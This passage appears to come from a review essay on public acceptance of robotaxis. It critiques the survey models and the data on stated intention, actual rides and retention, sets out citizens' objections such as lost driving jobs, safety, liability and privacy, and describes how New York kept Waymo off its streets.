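Comparisons between the machine and human drivers may matter a good deal for predicting acceptance. Digital Trends' *Faith in superior abilities of machines is key to accepting self-driving cars* describes a survey of 404 people in which the biggest difference between supporters and sceptics was whether they believed machines can outperform humans at driving. Openness to new technology in general mattered less. A scale that measures only how good the car seems will capture this comparative belief poorly.

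The push-pull-mooring model does better in theory, because it starts from the option people would be leaving. Taxi passengers would be leaving a taxi driver, and in the Chinese robotaxi survey unease about drivers predicted switching. People who drive themselves would be giving up their own driving, which they rate at the 76th percentile. Other people's reckless driving is not a drawback of their current car, and they would still face it in a robotaxi. This may be why concern about local driving was only weakly related to opinions of AI drivers in the Pew data. If so, that concern should make people want *other* drivers to switch, and should affect support for having self-driving cars on the roads more than the intention to ride in one.

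A questionnaire could show which driver people compare the self-driving car with by asking them to estimate, on the same scale, the risk of their own driving, the average local driver, a taxi driver and the self-driving car. A researcher could then calculate how much safer each person thinks the self-driving car is than each of the other three, and see which comparison best predicts support for the cars and which best predicts the wish to ride in one. This would add three questions to most surveys.

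## From stated intention to actual rides

Most people who have told researchers whether they want to ride in a self-driving car had never been in one when they answered. They read a paragraph or watched a short video, then had to imagine how the car would brake, how long it would take to arrive and what the trip would cost. Robotaxi companies now sell enough rides for researchers to compare these answers with what people do.

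### Answers about an imagined ride

Drivers in the 17-country survey rated how useful a Level 3 car would be before anyone could buy one. Simulations give people more to go on, but Deng and He point out that they also have limits. In "Wizard of Oz" studies, for example, a hidden human drives while the passenger believes the car is driving itself, and a human can't drive quite like a real robotaxi. The passengers Deng and He interviewed complained that robotaxis drive too cautiously and stop only at fixed points, problems that people who have only read about robotaxis are unlikely to consider.

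People who imagine a ride also don't have to pay a fare or wait for a car. Even with simpler services, people often don't act on their intentions. In Marx's review of switching studies, intention explained only about 31% of the variance in whether people switched.

UTAUT2 treats intention and use as separate constructs, so it could in principle show where they differ. Wei and colleagues measured both in an online survey between January and March 2022. They showed respondents a video and a written description of robotaxis, collected 2,048 responses and kept 1,284 after quality checks.

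| Predictor | Effect on intention | Total effect on "use" |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | 0.414 | 0.512 |
| Usefulness | 0.230 | 0.066 (not significant) |
| Enjoyment | 0.230 | 0.052 (not significant) |
| Value for money | 0.140 | 0.035 (not significant) |
| Ease of use | 0.002 (not significant) | 0.170 |
| Social influence | 0.040 (not significant) | 0.159 |
| Practical support | 0.062 (not significant) | −0.014 (not significant) |

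Intention had a coefficient of 0.504 on use. Taken literally, the table means that people plan to ride because robotaxis seem useful, fun and good value, but whether they do ride depends on ease of use and other people's views.

The "use" score can't be a record of rides, however, because only 237 of the 1,284 respondents (18.5%) had ever taken a robotaxi. Even if every rider had given the highest answer, 5, and everyone else the lowest, 1, the average would have been only 0.185 × 5 + 0.815 × 1 = 1.74. The actual averages for the three use statements were between 2.8 and 3.1, so many people who had never taken a robotaxi must have reported some use, perhaps because they were thinking of future rides or ordinary ride-hailing. The habit score has the same problem, since nobody can have a habit of using something they have never tried. Both scores probably measure keenness to use robotaxis,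 which would explain why they predict each other so well.

### Real fares in Wuhan

Cai and Wang (2026), in *From Trial to Deployment*, made the choice more realistic by surveying people in Wuhan, where Baidu runs its Apollo Go robotaxis on a large scale. They handed out questionnaires at more than 40 robotaxi pick-up and drop-off points in October 2024 and ran an online version in March 2025. After removing inattentive responses, including those completed in under seven minutes, they had 336 left. About 60% of respondents had ridden in a robotaxi, and more than 80% were between 20 and 39.

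Respondents ranked four ways of making each of ten trips, which were between 4 and 18 kilometres long. Cai and Wang took the robotaxi and ride-hailing fares and times from the companies' apps during the evening rush hour, and the figures for public transport and private cars from Baidu's maps. This is their example of a 4.7-kilometre trip:

| | Robotaxi | Taxi or ride-hailing | Public transport | Private car |
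|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost (yuan) | 10.42 | 12 | 2 | 19.74 |
| Waiting (minutes) | 5 | 6 | 7.5 | None |
| Total time (minutes) | 19 | 18 | 34 | 11 |
| Punctuality | 80% | 85% | 75% | 90% |

Cai and Wang write that subsidies kept robotaxi fares in Wuhan to roughly a third of taxi fares, but the robotaxi in this example costs only 13% less. Discounts may explain the difference. One of Deng and He's interviewees said a robotaxi trip cost seven or eight yuan and the same trip by taxi about 30, and another mentioned coupons for 30% or 40% off. Respondents who had used such coupons may have been thinking of much lower fares than the ones listed.

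The outcome was the number of trips, out of ten, for which a person ranked the robotaxi first. About half of respondents ranked it first for at least five. This is a better measure than agreement with a statement about future use, because preferring one option means giving up another. But it still doesn't record actual rides, and the people recruited at robotaxi stops were probably keener on robotaxis than most residents.

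Cai and Wang conclude that "cost sensitivity" (β = 0.79) and intention (0.29) were the strongest predictors of choosing the robotaxi, but the published t-values are only 0.44 and 0.42. A t-value is a coefficient divided by its standard error, and it normally has to reach about 2 to count as significant, so neither coefficient is distinguishable from zero. The model fit the data well overall, which means it reproduces the correlations among the answers, but its individual coefficients can still be unreliable. Trust and good service also had negative coefficients, which often happens when predictors are strongly correlated.

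The name "cost sensitivity" is also misleading. The statement most closely tied to this score was that the respondent would keep using robotaxis frequently even if fares matched or slightly exceeded those of traditional taxis, so a high score means a person cares less about price. Even if the coefficient were reliable, it would show only that people who would ride at full price also choose the robotaxi when it is cheaper. Cai and Wang instead read the result as a reason for generous subsidies.

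The direct survey answers are more informative about price. While 59% of respondents planned to use robotaxis regularly, only 36% said they would keep riding frequently at taxi prices or slightly above, and 34% said they would not. In YouGov's poll, 22% of Americans did not choose the human driver when price and convenience were equal. The Wuhan figure is higher, as one would expect when most of the sample had already ridden in a robotaxi, though the two questions are quite different.

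### What a first ride changes

Comparing riders with non-riders can't show how riding affects people, because the riders chose to ride. *Beyond Automation* (Shen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) studied a case where who got a robotaxi depended heavily on chance. In May 2022, a ride-hailing platform introduced robotaxis in one district of a major Chinese city, without advance notice and at about the price of its ordinary rides. Customers could request a robotaxi, a human driver or both. When they requested both, the platform sent whichever car was better for its overall efficiency, regardless of the customer's preferences or history.

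Shen and colleagues compared 5,813 customers who got a robotaxi at least once with 9,407 who requested one but always got a human driver. They counted rides for four months before and four months after the launch and calculated a difference in differences:

effect = (change in weekly rides, robotaxi group) − (change in weekly rides, human-driver group)

Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected both groups, such as the weather or a holiday. The result was 0.175 more rides a week, or about one extra ride every six weeks. This is a 23.2% increase over the human-driver group's average of 0.753. The gap persisted after the launch, so Shen and colleagues doubt that novelty explains it.

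About 40% of the extra rides came from requests that did not include a robotaxi. People who had tried a robotaxi thus seem to have used human drivers more, whereas the push-pull-mooring model treats the choice as a switch from one to the other. Some of these customers had probably moved from rival platforms. Among people known to also order through a competing aggregator, the share of requests made in the platform's own app rose by about six percentage points inside the robotaxi district and fell by 4.5 points outside it. Customers who apparently used only this platform also rode more inside the district, which suggests some new demand, though a few of them may have used rivals that the data don't cover.

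The increase in human-driven rides is less certain. When Shen and colleagues compared robotaxi passengers with similar customers who had never requested a robotaxi, total rides still rose by 0.227 a week, but the increase in rides requested without the robotaxi option shrank to 0.017 and was not statistically significant.

The assignment is also less random than it looks. The car for each request is assigned by chance, but the robotaxi group consists of everyone who got a robotaxi *at least once*. If each request had a 20% chance of bringing a robotaxi, a customer who made one request would have a 20% chance of joining that group, and a customer who made five would have a 67% chance. People who traveled more after the launch were therefore more likely to be in the robotaxi group, which would inflate the estimated effect. In one check, Shen and colleagues matched passengers with similar customers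 who had requested a robotaxi in the same week but got a human driver, and found an effect of 0.250 rides a week. This should remove some of the bias, but not all of it if the matched customers also never got a robotaxi later. A cleaner test would compare customers by whether their first request brought a robotaxi or a human driver, whatever they rode in afterwards.

The main comparison measured rides, not attitudes, and everyone in it had already wanted a robotaxi. The evidence on attitudes is more limited. Cai and Wang describe a 2022 field test in South Korea in which a good experience was associated with more trust and higher perceived usefulness, which were in turn associated with a stronger intention to ride. Earlier studies of first rides found that trust rose after highly automated driving and fell after some trials of slow shuttles. No study seems to have asked passengers the same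 questions before their first commercial robotaxi ride, just after it and again some months later, so it is unknown how much a ride changes people's minds, or for how long.

A platform like the one Shen and colleagues studied could test, at fairly low cost, whether riding in a robotaxi changes how safe people think it is. It could ask everyone who requests both a robotaxi and a car with a human driver how safe they expect a robotaxi to be, then repeat the question a week and six months later. The answers from those who got a human driver would show how much opinions change without a robotaxi ride.

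### Who takes the first ride

People who have ridden in self-driving cars tend to like them more. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, cites research in which people with prior exposure to automated vehicles were more likely to accept them. In Pew's February survey, 40% of past riders were extremely or very comfortable with driverless cars, compared with about 5% of everyone else, a figure calculated from the published shares. Rides may reassure people, or people who are already comfortable may be more likely to ride.

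American receipts suggest that Waymo riders and non-riders differ from the start. YipitData (2026), a market research firm, analysed emailed receipts from established Uber customers in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area and Phoenix, comparing 268 people who had used Waymo's own app with 9,493 who had never ridden with Waymo.

| Average ride-hailing trips in six months | January to June 2025 | January to June 2026 |
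|---|---|---|
| Waymo users | 22.8 | 25.3 |
| Never rode with Waymo | 12.9 | Fewer than 12.9 |

In 2026, the Waymo users took at least 12 more trips than the others. The gap was already 9.9 trips the year before, and the Waymo users' total had risen by only 2.5, so the 2026 figures alone could overstate Waymo's effect. Some of these users may have been riding with Waymo in early 2025 too, so Waymo could also explain part of the earlier gap. Still, heavy ride-hailing customers are the obvious people to try a new service.

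Uber trips fell at nearly the same rate in both groups, so the Waymo users did not clearly switch from Uber to Waymo. This fits the Chinese finding that robotaxis add trips as well as replace them. However, YipitData's sample of Waymo users is small and consists of unusually heavy early customers.

### Do riders come back?

Most people who try robotaxis may not keep using them. *Exploring Continuance Usage Behavior of Autonomous Ride-Hailing Vehicles* (2025) reports that 30% of users in Beijing's Yizhuang pilot zone were still active after six months, compared with 60% to 70% for traditional ride-hailing. Its explanation is that people try robotaxis out of curiosity or because of subsidies and then lose interest.

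The paper cites no source for these numbers, so nobody can check what "active" means or whether the two groups are comparable. The numbers might come from a company or a local official. The next reference in the text supports a general remark about commercial success and is a review of decision-making on the energy transition in transport. A robotaxi that serves only one district would lose customers who moved or changed jobs, even if they had liked it.

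American card data, by contrast, suggest stronger retention. Earnest Analytics' *Waymo retention leads Uber, Lyft as it expands coverage area* reports that more than 33% of Waymo's customers returned 13 quarters after their first payment, a higher share than for Uber or Lyft. If the Beijing figure were right and the measures were comparable, Waymo would have kept as large a share of its customers after three years as Yizhuang's services did after six months. But these customers must have been among Waymo's first, joining when the service was a novelty in the Phoenix area, and early enthusiasts may be more loyal than later customers.

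A company's own survey can make riders look more loyal than they are. The South China Morning Post's *WeRide robotaxis gain loyal passengers but fixed pick-up, drop-off spots irk some* describes a 2020 survey of about 650 passengers in Guangzhou by WeRide, a Chinese robotaxi company. Nearly 60% used the service for regular commutes and 28% rode at least once a week, but the rides were free at the time.

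The company's totals show that these passengers were not typical. WeRide completed 147,128 trips for more than 60,000 passengers in a year, an average of fewer than 2.5 trips per passenger. If 28% of those 60,000 had ridden weekly for ten weeks, they alone would have taken 168,000 trips. Frequent passengers were evidently much more likely to answer the survey, and most people who tried the service rode only once or a few times, even though it was free.

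### Which reasons outlast the first ride

A model whose only outcome is intention can't show whether people keep riding robotaxis for the same reasons they first tried one. Low fares, friends and curiosity drew in the riders Deng and He interviewed, who were all between 19 and 29. One of them, who had since taken more than 100 rides, said the first was "purely out of curiosity", but curiosity is unlikely to explain the rest. Smaller comforts, such as setting the temperature without asking a driver, may matter more by then.

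Enjoyment and usefulness still seem to matter once people have ridden in a robotaxi. *Use of Robotaxi Services for Sustainable Transportation* (2025) analyses answers from 425 people who had used one. Those who found it useful and enjoyable were more satisfied, those who saw more risk in it were less satisfied, and satisfied passengers were more likely to intend to ride again. The survey did not follow passengers over time, so it can't show whether their enjoyment was lasting or due to novelty.

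Trust and perceived risk still matter to people who have already ridden in a robotaxi. The paper with the Beijing retention figure also includes a survey of 312 Wuhan residents who had paid for at least one ride. Trust had the strongest direct effect on their intention to continue, and usefulness, fair prices and good value also mattered. Among the passengers Liu and colleagues surveyed in four Chinese cities, perceived risk was the strongest predictor. Both surveys, however, measured intention rather than actual rides.

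The model for the Wuhan riders explained about half of the variance in intention, far less than the 83% in the Level 3 survey. The riders' experience may be one reason, as de Winter and Nordhoff expected, but the two surveys also used different questions.

Ease of use matters less among actual riders, continuing a decline that had already begun in the pooled studies. Among the 425 passengers, difficulty in using the service did not significantly affect satisfaction, perhaps because hailing a robotaxi is much like hailing any other car by app. Friends clearly bring people in, and 59% of Cai and Wang's respondents said that friends' and family's use of robotaxis affected their own choice. But neither of the two passenger surveys included social influence as a predictor, so they can't show whether it still matters once people can rely on their own experience.

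Habit is the strongest predictor in the UTAUT2 survey but the least well measured. Measuring it requires testing whether the number of rides a person has taken predicts future rides after accounting for how much they like the service. Neither Wei and colleagues nor Shen and colleagues did this, although the platform's records would make it possible. Shen and colleagues found that the extra rides persisted, which could reflect a new habit or people continuing to choose a service they liked.

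Robotaxis can attract passengers without being cheaper than ordinary rides. The customers in Shen and colleagues' study rode more even though robotaxis cost about the same. In the United States, The Daily Upside's *Robotaxis break through rider resistance as operators vie for dominance* cites a summer 2025 comparison by Obi, a price-comparison firm, in which the typical Waymo ride cost 31% more than an Uber and 41% more than a Lyft. A company with a small fleet can fill its cars with people willing to pay that premium, even if most of the public would refuse to ride at any price. Low fares seem to matter most for getting people to try the service and for keeping those who, like a third of the Wuhan respondents, would not ride frequently at taxi prices.

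Waiting time is missing from the acceptance models altogether, although anyone who has chosen between two cars on a phone has probably compared it. Transport researchers include it in choice models, which give each option a score:

score = a − b × fare − c × waiting time − d × riding time

The probability of choosing the robotaxi over a taxi is then e^(robotaxi's score) ÷ (e^(robotaxi's score) + e^(taxi's score)). Suppose, for illustration, that b is 0.20 per yuan, c is 0.10 per minute and d is 0.05 per minute. Waiting one minute less is then worth c ÷ b = 0.5 yuan. In the Wuhan example, the robotaxi is 1.58 yuan cheaper, arrives one minute sooner and takes two minutes longer to drive the route. If people like both kinds of car equally, 58% would choose the robotaxi, or 50% if it cost the same as the taxi.

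The term a captures how people feel about the car itself, apart from the fare and the wait. If distrust lowered a by 0.5 for the robotaxi, only 45% would choose it at the discounted fare. Researchers could make a depend on trust and enjoyment, then calculate how many yuan off the fare or minutes off the wait would offset a given amount of distrust. Cai and Wang had the fares, times and rankings needed for this, but they analyzed only the number of first-place rankings. Their analysis therefore can't show whether a lower fare, a shorter wait or more trust would attract the most passengers.

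## Objections from people who may never ride

Most people in a city with robotaxis never book one, but they still drive beside the cars, cross the road in front of them and vote for the politicians who decide whether to allow them. Companies can learn from receipts and repeat rides how well their robotaxis sell, but not whether these people accept them.

### A customer's question and a citizen's question

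A consumer asks whether to ride in a self-driving car, and a citizen asks whether such cars should be on the street at all. Consumers who dislike robotaxis can take the bus instead. Citizens who oppose them want a rule that would also bind the neighbours who would like to ride. With every variable in standard deviations, a simple model of the two answers is:

intention to ride = a × benefit to me − b × risk to me + error

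support on the roads = c × benefit to me − d × risk to me + e × effect on other people + error

Technology-acceptance and push-pull models cover only the first equation. They were built for choices that hardly affect anyone else, such as choosing office software or a hairdresser, so they didn't need the last term. Researchers who keep the same predictors and only change the outcome from intention to support are assuming that e is zero.

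People who never ride in self-driving cars could also support them because of the benefits to others. In Opinium's *Public attitudes to driverless cars* (2026), a March survey of 2,050 UK adults, 31% named fewer drunk or dangerous drivers as a benefit and 21% named better transport for disabled people. A third saw no benefit.

The table shows how often people named particular worries in two other 2026 polls. YouGov asked Americans to choose any number of disadvantages of riding in a driverless taxi rather than one with a human driver. The Greater London Authority (GLA) asked Londoners for their main concerns about robotaxis but allowed only three, which lowers every share in its column.

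| Worry | Americans | Londoners | Nearest construct in the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost driving jobs | 59% | 25% | None |
| Technical failure | 59% | 39% | Perceived risk |
| Unexpected situations | 53% | 48% | Perceived risk |
| Collisions | Not offered | 41% | Perceived risk |
| Unclear liability | 40% | Not offered | Perceived risk, if it includes legal risk |
| Loss of privacy | 15% | 7% | Perceived risk, if it includes privacy |
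| More congestion | Not offered | 6% | None |

### Lost driving jobs

Job losses were Britons' greatest fear in the November survey that Jervis reported, but came only sixth among Londoners in the GLA poll five months earlier. This may be because Londoners could choose only three answers, so someone worried about collisions, breakdowns and emergencies had no choice left for job losses. Americans had no such limit, and as many of them chose job losses as technical failure, even though the question was about the disadvantages of *riding*, which doesn't put the passenger out of work.

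Unions warn that self-driving cars threaten hundreds of thousands of jobs. Morning Star's *More than 300,000 jobs at risk from robotaxis launching this summer* (2026) describes a GMB union conference in June where delegates agreed to call for laws to protect taxi and private-hire drivers from lost jobs and lower earnings. Another union, IWGB, says in its petition to the mayor of London, *Sadiq Khan, Say NO to driverless cars* (2026), that the UK has 300,000 such drivers in total, 100,000 of them in London. The Morning Star figure is therefore better read as the number of drivers exposed to competition than as a forecast of job losses.

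Worry about job losses may have little effect on whether people would use a self-driving car themselves. In *Towards the acceptance of autonomous vehicles*, Mihov, Pathak and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 working professionals in the UK, using a list of 17 factors drawn from earlier research and grouped under UTAUT. Thirteen factors influenced the interviewees' willingness to use a self-driving car. The other four, which had little or no influence, were the cars' effects on jobs, traffic congestion, the environment and mobility for people who can't drive. Only two interviewees raised job losses as a concern, and one of them worked in the taxi trade.

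All four of these factors are mainly about other people, as one would expect if consumers and citizens answer different questions. But the sample was small, the interviewees recruited one another, and all had held a driving licence for at least two years, so none needed a robotaxi for lack of a licence. Mihov and colleagues also asked about personal use, so the interviews don't show whether these factors would matter for *support*.

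An experiment could show whether worry about job losses lowers support for self-driving cars without lowering people's intention to ride in them. Researchers could tell a random half of respondents that robotaxi companies must pay into a fund for drivers who lose work, then ask everyone whether they would allow the cars and whether they would ride in one. If the fund raised support but not intention, job losses would be an objection people hold as citizens, one that a model of intention to ride would not capture.

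### Danger and blocked streets

Robotaxi passengers accept a risk when they get in, but pedestrians and cyclists have no say in whether one drives past them. When YouGov asked Americans which was safer to encounter at a crosswalk, 61% chose a car with an average human driver and 11% a driverless car. In the same poll, 62% said they would feel unsafe as a pedestrian in a city with driverless cars, compared with 26% in a city without them.

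These results seem to contradict Hulse and colleagues, whose respondents thought self-driving cars less risky to walk near, but that sample was unusually friendly to the technology and rated each kind of car separately. The American answers lean slightly in the same direction, since 11% thought the driverless car safer to meet on foot and only 7% thought it safer to ride in. That difference is far too small to reverse their opinion of the car.

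The polls give little evidence on blocked streets and emergency vehicles. San Francisco's fire chief complained in 2023 that robotaxis had got in the way of fire crews, but neither poll covered this. The most common worry in London was how the car would respond to unexpected situations, which could refer to an ambulance behind it or a child running out in front. Opinion on ordinary traffic was divided in the American poll, where 25% expected driverless cars to improve congestion and 28% expected them to make it worse.

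### Liability, cameras and control

Liability matters to passengers, who may fear being blamed for a crash, and to anyone the car hits, who needs to know whom to sue. In the British interviews, nine of the 21 people wanted an extensive legal framework, and in the American poll, 40% chose "liability confusion after accidents". Neither the interviews nor the poll separated passengers' worries from bystanders'.

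Pollsters also ask about privacy mainly from the passenger's side. Only 7% of Londoners put personal data among their top three concerns, though just 17% would trust robotaxi companies a great deal or a fair amount to collect and analyse it. More Americans listed "more privacy" as an advantage of a driverless taxi (26%) than listed "less privacy" as a disadvantage (15%), probably because there is no driver to overhear them. But a robotaxi's cameras also film people on the pavement, who get no ride in return. None of these questions covers that filming, so the low figures don't show that the public is unconcerned about street surveillance.

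Evidence about corporate control is just as indirect. Opinium found that 41% of UK adults would let only companies from the UK or allied countries operate driverless vehicles on British roads, while 24% disagreed and 35% didn't know. That rule might keep out Chinese companies such as Baidu, but it would admit Waymo and Uber. In its petition, the IWGB objects to large technology companies in general and says London's streets belong to the people who live and work there. Someone could agree with the petition but disagree with Opinium's statement because they would object to an American monopoly too.

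### Sharing the road and riding, in the same survey

Researchers need to ask the same people about both public support and intention to use to find out whether the two are separate. Tennant, Stares and Howard (2019), in *Public discomfort at the prospect of autonomous vehicles*, reviewed 58 surveys published between 2014 and January 2018 and found that few covered sharing the road with the cars. They list 17 that asked anything about how the cars would interact with other road users. Tennant and colleagues consider this a serious gap, because most people will encounter self-driving cars on the road before they ride in one. They cite a mid-range forecast that Level 4 vehicles will make up 27% of American vehicles in 2035, which would leave most drivers in ordinary cars.

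An online survey in July and August 2016 covered 11,827 licensed drivers in 11 European countries. The tyre company Goodyear paid for the survey but had no part in the paper that reported it. Respondents rated on a seven-point scale how comfortable they would be using a driverless car and driving alongside one.

| | Uncomfortable | Comfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Using a driverless car | 44% | 26% |
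| Driving alongside driverless cars | 41% | 29% |

The two answers had a correlation of 0.82, so people who disliked the idea of riding in the cars mostly disliked sharing the road with them too. The true link may be even closer, because answers to single questions are imprecise. When Tennant and colleagues repeated both questions at the end of the survey, only 61% of respondents gave the same answer about using a self-driving car and 53% about driving alongside one. With answers that unstable, the correlation would probably not be much higher than 0.82 even if both questions measured a single attitude.

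This is the best evidence that a model of intention can also explain what citizens think. An important limit is that Tennant and colleagues did not ask whether the cars should be allowed. Comfort with driving alongside a robotaxi depends mostly on one's own safety, so a driver could feel comfortable next to one and still want to ban it for the sake of taxi drivers.

They also combined answers about riding in self-driving cars and sharing the road with them into one scale, and tried to explain the scores country by country. Optimism about technology went with more favourable views in all 11 countries, and enjoyment of driving went with less favourable ones. "Driving sociability" also went with less favourable views in eight of the 11. Drivers scored as more sociable if they agreed with statements about being considerate on the road and disagreed with combative ones. In Belgium, a sociability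 score one point higher on a five-point scale went with views about 0.30 points less favourable on a five-point scale, nearly half a standard deviation.

Neither push-pull nor technology-acceptance models have a variable for driving sociability. People who think of traffic as cooperation may doubt that a computer will let them through at a blocked lane, or they may like dealing with other drivers. The combined scale can't show whether they are less willing to ride, less willing to share the road, or both. A push-pull model would treat enjoyment of driving as a tie to the present car, but that enjoyment could also give people, as citizens, a reason to fear a future in which human driving becomes rare.

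### How New York kept robotaxis out

A city can refuse robotaxis regardless of how many residents would ride in them. Popa (*New York City has defeated Waymo*, 2026) reported in June that opposition from the mayor, the taxi lobby and labour unions had blocked Waymo, which was then operating in ten other American cities. Sayers (*New York City Is Keeping Waymo Off Its Streets For Now*, 2026) did not expect Waymo's service to arrive in New York for some time.

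The opponents don't need to persuade most New Yorkers, because a company must get approval from both the city and the state to test self-driving cars in the city. Khalifeh (2026), in *Are Tesla’s Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?*, quotes the city's transport department on this rule. The department also said that Tesla needed no permit for the Cybercabs New Yorkers had been seeing, because a person was supervising at the wheel. Tesla had not told the department that the cars were there.

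The mayor, the taxi lobby and the unions most obviously share a concern for drivers' livelihoods, so that objection probably decided the matter. The public dispute over safety came only later. *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report* (Nessen, 2026) describes a July report from a Hunter College team led by Sam Schwartz, a former city traffic commissioner and taxi driver. The team first reported that Waymo's cars were less safe than New York's for-hire vehicles, but retracted the report after Waymo pointed out significant flaws. In the revised version, Waymo's cars had 62% fewer crashes with injuries and 87% fewer with serious injury or death. Schwartz said there were "still problems".

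The timing suggests that crash figures did not settle the dispute. The city was keeping Waymo out before the report appeared and has continued to do so since the correction. In November, the mayor nominated three "worker advocates" to fight for taxi drivers (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Nominates Three Worker Advocates to Fight for Taxi Drivers*, 2026). The announcement concerned drivers' rising costs rather than robotaxis, but it is a sign of how much influence drivers have at City Hall.

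Supporters have relied on an argument that the push-pull model does include. Ramsay (2026) noted in *Early Addition* in September that Christine Quinn, a former speaker of the City Council, had joined a new nonprofit that wants Waymo in New York and says driverless cabs are safer for vulnerable women. The argument reflects the fear of human drivers that Liu and colleagues measured among Chinese passengers, but supporters are using it to call for rule changes on behalf of other people, some of whom might never have ridden in a robotaxi.

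Public opinion may have made the refusal easier. In YouGov's May poll, 44% of people in the Northeast were very worried about driverless cars, compared with 22% in the West, where Waymo is much better established. The Northeast sample had only 198 people and covered far more than New York City. The difference could come from experience with the cars, what local politicians say about them, or something else.

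Opponents also feel more strongly than supporters. In the US, 30% of people strongly opposed driverless taxis in their town and 8% strongly supported them. Among Londoners in the GLA poll, the figures were 23% and 7%. A taxi driver who could lose their livelihood has much more reason to lobby a politician than a passenger who might save a few minutes. Survey models predict the average person's answer, so they would miss this imbalance even if they included concern about jobs.

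The New York decision may influence other cities. The IWGB petition cites it as a precedent and asks London's mayor to follow it.

### Can the existing constructs absorb these objections?

Defenders of the acceptance models can reply that the models need no new constructs, because citizens' objections already affect intention through constructs that researchers measure. If neighbours and newspapers turn against robotaxis, a person's score for social influence or subjective norm should fall. Perceived risk can include danger to pedestrians, legal risk and surveillance.

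The argument works fairly well for risk. The three most common worries in London are all about the car failing or crashing, and 18 of the 21 people in the British interviews raised safety and security. However, researchers would have to reword their statements. Liu and colleagues asked passengers whether a robotaxi might malfunction "during a trip", which leaves out the cyclist beside it. Researchers could easily add a few statements about harm to other people and test whether such harm predicts support better than personal risk.

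Social influence is less promising, because the survey statements usually used to measure it are only about using the car. In the interviews by Mihov and colleagues, ten people said social influence might affect them, and almost all meant advice from friends, relatives or experts on whether the technology was any good. Such advice helps people decide whether to buy, but someone may object to what robotaxis do to drivers' wages even if all their friends recommend the service.

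Liao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Top-down norms and psychological empowerment*, define subjective norms more broadly, as pressure from family and friends but also from customs, laws and the media. They argue that acceptance in China works "top-down", with government and society leading and individuals adjusting. They add personal norms, a sense of moral duty that makes people feel guilty when they ignore it. Their structural equation model of answers from 412 Chinese respondents links both kinds of norm to acceptance, partly through three forms of "psychological empowerment". Cognitive empowerment is roughly understanding the technology, emotional empowerment is enjoying and trusting it, and behavioural empowerment is feeling capable and in control and getting real benefits from it.

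Behavioural empowerment had the strongest direct effect on acceptance, about twice that of cognitive empowerment and 3.2 times that of emotional empowerment. It also accounted for the largest part of both norms' indirect effects, roughly 46% to 50%. So even in a model designed around social and moral pressure, what the car does for its user explains much of the link between that pressure and acceptance.

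The study can't show that the state shapes opinion, because its survey covered one country at one time. Comparing regions before and after a local government endorsed robotaxis would be a better test. In the Norwegian experiment by Aasvik and colleagues, a text that mentioned official approval hardly raised trust, which is some evidence against a large effect. But Norwegians may respond to official approval differently from Chinese respondents, and one short text is much weaker than years of government policy.

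Personal norms come closest to a citizen's view, because they concern duty rather than advantage. Liao and colleagues treat them as a reason to accept self-driving cars, assuming that autonomous driving is good for the environment. But a feeling of duty towards taxi drivers would be a reason to reject the cars. Researchers would need to measure the two duties separately, since a single "moral obligation" score would mix people who feel they ought to ride with people who feel they ought to refuse.

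People who want more regulation of driverless cars do not necessarily oppose them. In the American poll, 71% wanted more regulation but only 51% opposed driverless taxis in their own town, so at least a fifth of the sample wanted stricter rules but was not opposed. Highways News' *Britons ‘cautious but curious’ about driverless taxis* reports that in a British survey of 1,540 people in March, a clear majority wanted government and regulators to act before robotaxi services grow. For such people, regulation may be a condition of support, which none of the standard constructs captures.

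New York's refusal fits poorly under UTAUT's practical support construct, though a defender of the model could classify it there. The construct covers respondents' own knowledge and access to help, and under UTAUT a low score should reduce their intention to ride. A New Yorker who recently enjoyed a robotaxi ride in San Francisco may know how to use one and intend to ride again, but still can't hail one at home.
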